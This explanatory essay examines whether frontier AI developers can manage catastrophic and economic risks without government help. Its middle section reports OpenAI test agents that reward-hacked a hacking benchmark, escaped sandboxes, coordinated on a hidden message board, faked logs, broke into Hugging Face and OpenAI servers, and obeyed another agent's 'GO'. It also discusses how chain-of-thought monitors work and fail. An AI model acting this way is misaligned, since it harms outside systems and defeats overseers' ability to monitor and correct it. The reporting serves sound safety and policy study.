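# Whether Frontier AI Developers Can Manage Catastrophic and Economic Risks Without Public Backing

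## What does it mean to ask for public backing?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of laboratories in the US and China dominate the field (Fortune, 2026). The US developers include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

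A model is a program that learns its behaviour from very large amounts of data instead of following rules that engineers write by hand. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a task and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. An agent can work for hours or days without a person approving each step. Agents have made talk of danger much less abstract because they can act on their own, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does nothing until somebody follows it.

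The people who run frontier AI companies say that they cannot handle the dangers of AI alone and that governments must do part of the job. Public backing can mean any of four things: legal authority, expertise and security help, money or guarantees, and public ownership or a public share of the gains. People often conflate these in public debate, which is a mistake because a company can want one of them and firmly oppose another.

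### The two dangers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of loss of control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Economic disruption is a separate kind of problem from the first two, which are failures of safety.

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The usual suspected cause is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Amodei's main example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that in 6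 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is decent evidence of misalignment but much weaker evidence for the damage figure, which depends on Amodei's guess about how fast capabilities will grow.

Misuse can happen without misalignment, when a model does what its user asks and the user wants to break into a bank or grow a pathogen. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treated the cyber risk as already present, citing Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview and the threat that such models pose to finance and critical infrastructure. Amodei was more tentative about biological risks, writing only that they may soon follow. They could also be harder to manage, since an attacker with a pathogen has a strong advantage over defenders.

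Catastrophic risk is the chance that misuse or loss of control of AI causes mass deaths or at least hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People disagree about how large that chance is, and even those who warn about it acknowledge that they may be wrong. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) conceded that AI might advance more slowly than expected and that some or all of the risks might never materialise.

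Economic disruption means a rapid loss of jobs or income, or a sharp concentration of wealth, caused by AI doing work that people were paid for. The best-known forecast of job losses is Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, compared it with Amodei's forecast in early 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. By January 2026 this was largely true inside Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was about 20% to 40%. So Amodei predicted what the models could do better than he predicted how quickly other businesses would adopt them, and job losses depend on that adoption.

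Economic disruption also involves concentrated gains. If a few companies own the systems that do much of the world's paid work, their shareholders will receive the income from it. Amodei has warned of personal fortunes in the trillions and the political influence they would bring. He told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power already gathering in the industry, Fortune reported. OpenAI likewise says it does not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. Both companies have publicly acknowledged the problem, though doing so required no sacrifice from them.

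A safety failure happens when a model malfunctions or falls into the wrong hands, but economic disruption can happen even when the model works as its customers hoped. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with present-day systems and leave the economic and social effects. A developer could fix every safety flaw in its models and still put many people out of work, perhaps even more of them, since employers trust a reliable system with more jobs.

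### How the appeals developed

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, date the main events of the autumn. The earlier ones go back to Senate testimony.

- **July 2023:** Amodei gives the US Senate testimony in favour of regulating AI.
- **26 January 2026:** Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*, which favours limited rules until stronger evidence arrives.
- **June 2026:** Amodei publishes *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes a government power to block unsafe models.
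- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slower gains in capability.
- **29 September 2026:** President Trump and the heads of leading companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei proposes principles for legislation, OpenAI's leaders propose shared limits on superintelligence, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorses a global pact on human control.

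The requests became firmer over those ten months. In January Amodei wanted the least burdensome rules that would work, and by June he thought binding regulation was overdue because, in his view, the risks were no longer hypothetical. Amodei also wrote most of what is on this list. Other companies' leaders have endorsed the general direction, often in a sentence or two, but they may not accept the particulars.

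### Four forms of public backing

Legal authority is the power to make a company do something, or stop doing it, whether or not the company agrees. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep an unsafe aircraft from flying. Amodei wants governments to have a comparable power over the release of frontier models. A company can't create this power on its own, because its rules apply only to itself.

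Public backing can include expertise and security help, which draws on knowledge and abilities that a government has and a private firm lacks. One example is help preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer can hire good security engineers, but it cannot run an intelligence service, and it may need the help of one if the thieves work for a foreign state. Amodei's proposals would have developers work with the government against what he calls major threat actors.

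People usually take "backing" to mean money, and it matters who gets it. Wage insurance, one of the measures Amodei suggests, pays workers who have to take a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries. Someone whose salary fell from $80,000 to $60,000 would receive $20,000 a year for as long as the scheme ran, and the developer would receive nothing.

A guarantor, by contrast, pays nothing at the outset but promises to cover a loss if one occurs. For example, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier developers use, agreed to guarantee financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. It considered committing as much as $250 billion before cutting this to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The figure announced in August was $105 billion, and in return OpenAI promised to use only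 Nvidia equipment at the site. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) adds that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Nvidia's shareholders bear the risk and gain chip sales. If a government made the same promise, taxpayers would bear the risk. A public promise to cover losses that private parties cannot or will not bear is called a backstop. Economists worry that backstops create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

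Public ownership, or a public share of the gains, sends money from companies to the public. Deutscher (2026) gives an example in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. If a company came to be worth $2 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $100 billion, and the public would hold it without having taxed anyone. Taxes can also share the gains without public ownership. Amodei mentions a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) and suggests funding it by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax rate on capital gains.

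Asking for one form of public backing does not mean asking for the others. Amodei's November essay is the best test case because he asks for a great deal of law in it. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also writes that regulation should not weaken existing tort liability (the rules under which people can sue those who carelessly harm them), and that a company that has complied with AI legislation should remain open to such suits. He is asking for legal authority while refusing one kind of financial protection. Wanting a regulator also does not mean wanting state ownership. In June, Amodei wrote that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to governments or to companies.

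OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, but they do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their November statement therefore leaves unclear how much legal authority OpenAI wants, even though the company has reportedly considered giving the government an ownership stake. The signatories of the White House accord ask less of the state than either. They promised voluntary steps and acknowledged that it might make sense to write them into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

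Critics who think a company asking for regulation wants a rescue need separate evidence for that. Inviting regulation is also not an offer to pay for anything. Different forms of public backing can conflict. For example, a government that owns 5% of a developer gains when the developer's shares rise, which gives it a reason to hesitate before blocking a profitable model.

### What managing a risk requires

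Managing a risk involves four jobs: knowing how large it is, reducing it, getting rivals to reduce it too, and paying for the harm that remains. A company may do some of these well and others badly, so the claim that it can or cannot "manage" a risk is too vague to argue about.

**Knowing the size of a risk.** The size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A 1% yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster is an expected loss of $5 billion a year. Nobody knows either number with any confidence for frontier models, and investigating the wrong things more closely does not help. Anthropic has run into this problem with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Amodei writes that with a rigid list of requirements, items that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort while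 some of the biggest sources of risk are missing from the list. For economic risks, the obstacle is access to data. Anthropic can track how people use Claude, but it cannot see whether a bookkeeper who lost a job in March had found another by June. Governments have a better chance of finding out because they collect tax and employment records.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risks depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices would make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe this, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to show others how to do it responsibly, and calls even Anthropic's best practice woefully inadequate. The main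 question is whether careful engineering is still enough once a system is far more capable than the people overseeing it. OpenAI's leaders are closer to Mowshowitz than to Amodei on this question. They warned, in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote, that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

**Getting rivals to do the same** is a separate task, and some invented numbers show why it matters. Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent (they probably aren't, since developers use similar methods). The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer eliminates its risk and the others change nothing, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.98⁴, about 7.8%. If all five halve their risk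 instead, it falls further, to 1 − 0.99⁵, about 4.9%.

But caution slows a developer down and loses it sales, and a rival that skips it can pull ahead. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it argues careful developers will be left behind without shared rules. Yet in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also credit competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, which is half of the economic danger. Competition therefore helps spread the gains but also puts careful developers at a disadvantage. It also limits what one company can do for workers, because a developer that declined to sell labour-saving systems would mostly lose customers to one that did.

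Asking for public backing can mean asking the public to help pay for the harm that remains after safeguards, since no safeguard brings a risk to zero. Economists call a cost that falls on people who didn't cause it an externality. Tort law is supposed to shift such costs back to the company at fault, and for ordinary harms it often can. It works less well for a catastrophe, because the damage can exceed what the company owns. A developer with $100 billion could pay for only a fifth of a $500 billion disaster, even if a court found it clearly to blame. Tort law hardly applies to lost jobs. A worker whose employer lawfully replaces them with a cheaper system ordinarily has nobody to sue, so the worker or the taxpayer bears the cost unless the employer or the developer chooses to help.

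## How well have companies' own safeguards worked?

The better a developer's own safeguards work, the less harm is left for others to pay for. Developers describe these safeguards in safety frameworks that look orderly on paper. The events of 2026 give a good idea of how closely developers have followed them in practice.

### From threshold to release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs if it crosses them. One threshold is the ability to give serious help to someone with only basic scientific training who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic tests new models for this ability before release. When it tested Claude Opus 4, it could not show that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out either, so it adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It released the model in May 2025 with tighter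 security around the weights and filters that block help with making such weapons.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a second executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough for release. They may ask outsiders for advice, but no outsider has a veto. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, such as those of February and August 2026, in which it argues for its assessment of how much danger its current models pose.

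This method succeeded with Opus 4. Anthropic found a possible risk before release and accepted some drawbacks to address it, although nobody can count how many attacks, if any, the filters prevented. But the method's steps lead up to a release, so they help less when a model does damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

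Much of what outsiders know about the incident comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI let two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work on its premises for six days in July and August. METR published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

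OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a target program, and no other route, to reach a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs tests like this to learn what a model could do if misused, so it had left off some of the safeguards in the customer version. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computers with restricted internet access, and most were supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

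Many of the tasks had no solution. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the assigned flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 of 898 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them began leaving notes for the others in a service they all used to download software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

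The agents had very little to gain by breaking into Hugging Face. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those flags. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would also read their logs and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. METR concludes that they broke in mainly to find out how the check worked. They also practised falsifying their own logs. About 7% of the logs that METR examined contained faked entries, all of them small tests.

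Some 700 agents joined the attack. METR read their chains of thought, the text a model produces while it works on a problem. The agents recognised there that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went along with it because it might help the group. A few refused, including one that OpenAI quotes as writing "clearly unethical. We won't." But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

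According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. On 19 July agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

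Hugging Face reacted first, shutting the agents out on 13 July and announcing a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about the company's own network on 19 July. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the intruder was probably OpenAI.

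### What OpenAI knew beforehand

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several earlier signs of its models breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to ExploitGym agents and advise that nobody needs to stop the test.
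- **4–5 July:** Heavy traffic from agents knocks out the shared software service. Investigators find that agents have given themselves administrator powers over it.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after closing the gaps it has found.
- **8 July:** Agents build a new message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. Another part of the company had the key observation almost six weeks before those leaders needed it.

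Two employees had also emailed top executives, months before the attack, to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no extra security measures followed. They spoke anonymously, but the newspaper saw the emails, and OpenAI itself found that its monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong.

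Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) dates the first complaints about security to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times investigation, adds that independent researchers found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages, source code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI at first dismissed them. Employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved.

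OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers report. He also said that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some of its development. None of this disputes the emails. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, blamed greed and called for new management. Greed may well have played a part, but the executives gave a release date as their reason, and every developer with competitors has release dates to meet.

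### Which failures had known fixes?

OpenAI already had tools that would probably have stopped the attack. It uses other models to read its agents' chains of thought and flag dangerous plans. Before July, this monitoring covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate makes the earlier tools look somewhat better than they were, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident. Still, the agents wrote about their plans openly and at great length, so even a mediocre monitor should have caught some of them.

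OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Even that reduction may be too small for tests on this scale. If 1,000 out of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack something, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

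Preventing several other failures would have taken only time and attention. OpenAI gave large numbers of agents the same login to the shared service. It let them work for days on tasks that no model had solved, and had not trained them well enough to stop and report that a task was broken. Staff who saw something strange had no clear rule about whom to tell. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in training that rewards successful actions. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures are sensible, and OpenAI could have taken all of them in June.

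Other problems have no known solution. The agents were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Researchers described this behaviour at least a decade ago, and OpenAI says it has invested heavily in catching it, yet the cheating has become more complex as models have improved. In one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe hidden files and network settings became more common over time, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI can patch each trick it finds, but nobody has a method that reliably trains a model not to cheat when it would otherwise fail a task.

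The agents also took on goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, correctly reasoning in its chain of thought that its instructions did not cover real infrastructure. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if someone with authority had approved. OpenAI is building training exercises that teach models to distrust such orders. The exercises may be effective against this pattern, but OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

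Sandboxes have a similar limitation. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. More testing will find more flaws but cannot show that none are left, and the models are also getting better at finding flaws.

Monitoring, the most promising remedy, works only as long as a model's chain of thought reflects what it is doing. METR found that the agents tried to disguise their actions but not their reasoning. Future models may disguise both. In a September letter to Altman, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that changes by OpenAI had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit and more prone to deception.

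The amount of text is also a problem. METR had around 1,300 logs, many of them millions of words long or nearly so. No human team could read them in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes that took METR some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR did not catch them lying, but says it might not have noticed if they had. Supervising thousands of agents already requires other AI systems, and people can't yet be sure that those systems are honest.

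### Other incidents, and what companies got right

Tests have also gone wrong at developers other than OpenAI. 杨 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their most advanced systems left a test environment and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge. At Anthropic, agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Amodei called the Anthropic cases similar to OpenAI's but less severe, and argued that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

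By late September the Times had counted more than ten incidents at OpenAI, the most of any company. In some, the company's systems tried, without instructions, to break into organisations and a US government website. In others, they hid errors, invented data or put files on the public internet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, blamed poor security and careless training at OpenAI, and said the other companies were not much better.

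The ranking deserves some caution because a company will look worse if it searches harder for bad behaviour and publishes what it finds. OpenAI's count is high partly because its models seriously misbehaved, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap comes from differences in reporting.

OpenAI also got some things right in July. Its staff found the agents' administrator access within a day or so of the outage, took the service offline, and on 6 July reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog, which benefited JFrog's other customers. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected its models to the break-in, and told the public a day later. It then shut down the research model, locked away its weights and published a long technical report that includes the warnings it had missed.

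OpenAI's disclosure was only partly voluntary. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so OpenAI could not have counted on staying anonymous for long. But OpenAI also told the public about the missed alert of 27 June and the observation in May, which Hugging Face's evidence would not have revealed. Other developers can learn more from those than from the break-in.

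The safeguards on released products also held up better than those inside the laboratory. When OpenAI ran its products' automatic reviewer on logs from the attack, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. Developers seem reasonably good at putting known protections around the models they sell, but in 2026 they were much worse at protecting people outside the company from models still in development.

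### How well do companies know their own models?

Outside reviewers can compare what a company publishes with its internal records, so their reports are some of the best evidence of how well the company understands its own risks. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and the results differed considerably by subject.

METR has been fairly positive about Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the chance that a model secretly works against the people who run it. The pilot exercise was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared unredacted drafts for it, arguing that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. These reviews assume some good faith, and METR said its 2025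 methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

METR has been more critical about research acceleration. Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If this goes fast enough, a developer's tests and safeguards will always have been designed for the previous model. Anthropic therefore has an early-warning threshold for recursive self-improvement, and has to judge from its own data whether it has reached that threshold.

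Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the danger from automated research was low. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how much the models helped them. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers. Earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. The argument also had a gap, because research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automates it.

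In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The unpublished version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

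The public statement was literally true, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement, and a reader would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models.

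METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

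The main measurement behind this is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain too.

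Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to the report, redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a respectable safety reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research would make the race worse. But a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

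Full access did not settle the matter either. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. So Anthropic's August wording concealed some doubt from the public, but the company had no clear answer to withhold. If a law required it to publish everything, outsiders would get the same confusing data.

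### Embedded evaluators in practice

Reviews of finished reports depend on what a company chooses to write down. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and processes. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September and called on governments to require them at other developers. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models, but he does not list stopping a training run among their duties.

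METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the closest thing so far to a trial, although they began a month before Amodei's announcement. METR was able to compare Anthropic's private estimate with its public one, which no outsider could have done from public documents. It published the comparison even though it made Anthropic look less than candid. That is a good sign about METR's independence and, to some extent, about Anthropic, which allowed the publication.

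METR's six days at OpenAI were too short to count as embedding, but they show how much access matters. OpenAI first provided about 285 logs that its own staff had selected. After METR pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set of 1,196 logs, which changed and greatly extended the findings. The investigators could not use the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to make requests, most of which OpenAI granted.

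OpenAI also decided what the investigation could cover. It excluded how well its safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded everything after 13 July, including the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. Senator Blumenthal's letter cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the incident. METR's account supports those reports on scope but counts against them on redactions, since METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the investigators noted in the text.

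METR takes no payment from developers for these assessments, though it accepts free use of their models, worth about $400,000 at OpenAI. It also faces a subtler pressure because it needs companies to invite it back. The investigators admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but unlike a bank supervisor, it depends on the companies it assesses for access.

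Evaluators are also slower than the developers they watch. METR's finding of low catastrophic risk covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. More than four months later, on 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that people at both companies worry that some of their unreleased models may be too dangerous ever to release. More than two dozen sources described a widening gap between what the models can do and how well people can control them. These fears don't measure the risk, and employees of an AI company may overrate the power of what they are building. But unlike the public, they have seen these models, and the two OpenAI employees who raised the alarm about monitoring were right.

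## Can companies restrain one another without law?

Other developers share OpenAI's pressure to release models quickly. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They wanted the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. In principle, though, their employers could agree among themselves to slow gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Whether such an agreement would last depends mostly on how much a company would gain by breaking it.

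### Why companies rush

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team whose capability minus its safety level is highest. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to that team's safety level. A winner that chose 0.7, for example, has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

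The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's best safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would tempt the follower to drop its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4.

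A leader with a close rival can therefore take very few precautions without risking its lead. Surprisingly, the danger in the model also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because teams that know the race is close cut more corners. So it may be good for companies to tell each other about their safety practices but bad for them to reveal how far ahead they are. The percentages aren't forecasts, since the model assumes one race with one winner, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from small accidents.

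A simpler example shows what an agreement would have to do. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pace or rush. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the company that gets it.

| | B paces | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If company B paces itself, company A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by pacing itself. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing and 1 by pacing itself. A always gets 2 more by rushing, and B faces the same choice. So both rush and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both paced themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

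A penalty can solve the problem if a company that rushes loses more than 2 on average, including the times it isn't caught. With a fine of 3, the chance of detection must exceed two in three, because 3 × 2/3 = 2. With a fine of 10, a chance of just over one in five would be enough. Embedded evaluators could make detection more likely, but somebody still has to impose the fine, and companies can't fine each other unless they sign a contract that a court will enforce.

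Companies can also punish a rival that rushes by rushing in return. If the game repeats, a company that breaks the agreement gains 2 once, then loses 3 in every later round because each company gets 3 instead of 6. The prospect of that loss deters it as long as each round has a better than 40% chance of leading to another. Petrol stations can keep prices high this way without speaking to each other, but they display their prices, while AI companies do much of their work in secret. Recursive self-improvement might also put one company so far ahead that its rivals could no longer punish it.

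Now suppose that a company that rushes alone gets only 4, perhaps because customers and good researchers avoid it. If A expects B to pace, A should pace too, since 6 beats 4. If A expects B to rush, A should still rush, since 3 beats 1. Trust alone can now sustain pacing, and A should pace whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. With more companies, A needs more confidence in each one. If A had four rivals and any one of them could spoil the outcome by rushing, A would need to be about 84% sure that each would pace, because 0.84⁴ is roughly one half.

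*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four amount to changes in the table: a higher reward for pacing together, a smaller loss from pacing alone, a smaller gain from rushing alone, and a worse result when everybody rushes. Much of the disagreement about voluntary restraint is over whether a company that rushes alone gets about 8 or about 4. A chief executive who thinks the first company to build superintelligence will dominate the others will say 8 or more. One who thinks that company would lose control of the superintelligence should say much less than 4.

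### The race to the top

Amodei thinks that a company can change its rivals' incentives by setting a good example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and some of them care a lot about safety. A company that adopts a responsible practice attracts these people, so its rivals, whatever their motives, must copy the practice or keep losing them. The company can also publish safety research that others can adopt, and risk analyses that help the public oversee the whole industry.

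To encourage this process, Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen similar effects with customers and the media. In the two-company example, these effects would add to the payoff from pacing. If they added more than 2, a company would pace even if its rival rushed, and the dilemma would disappear.

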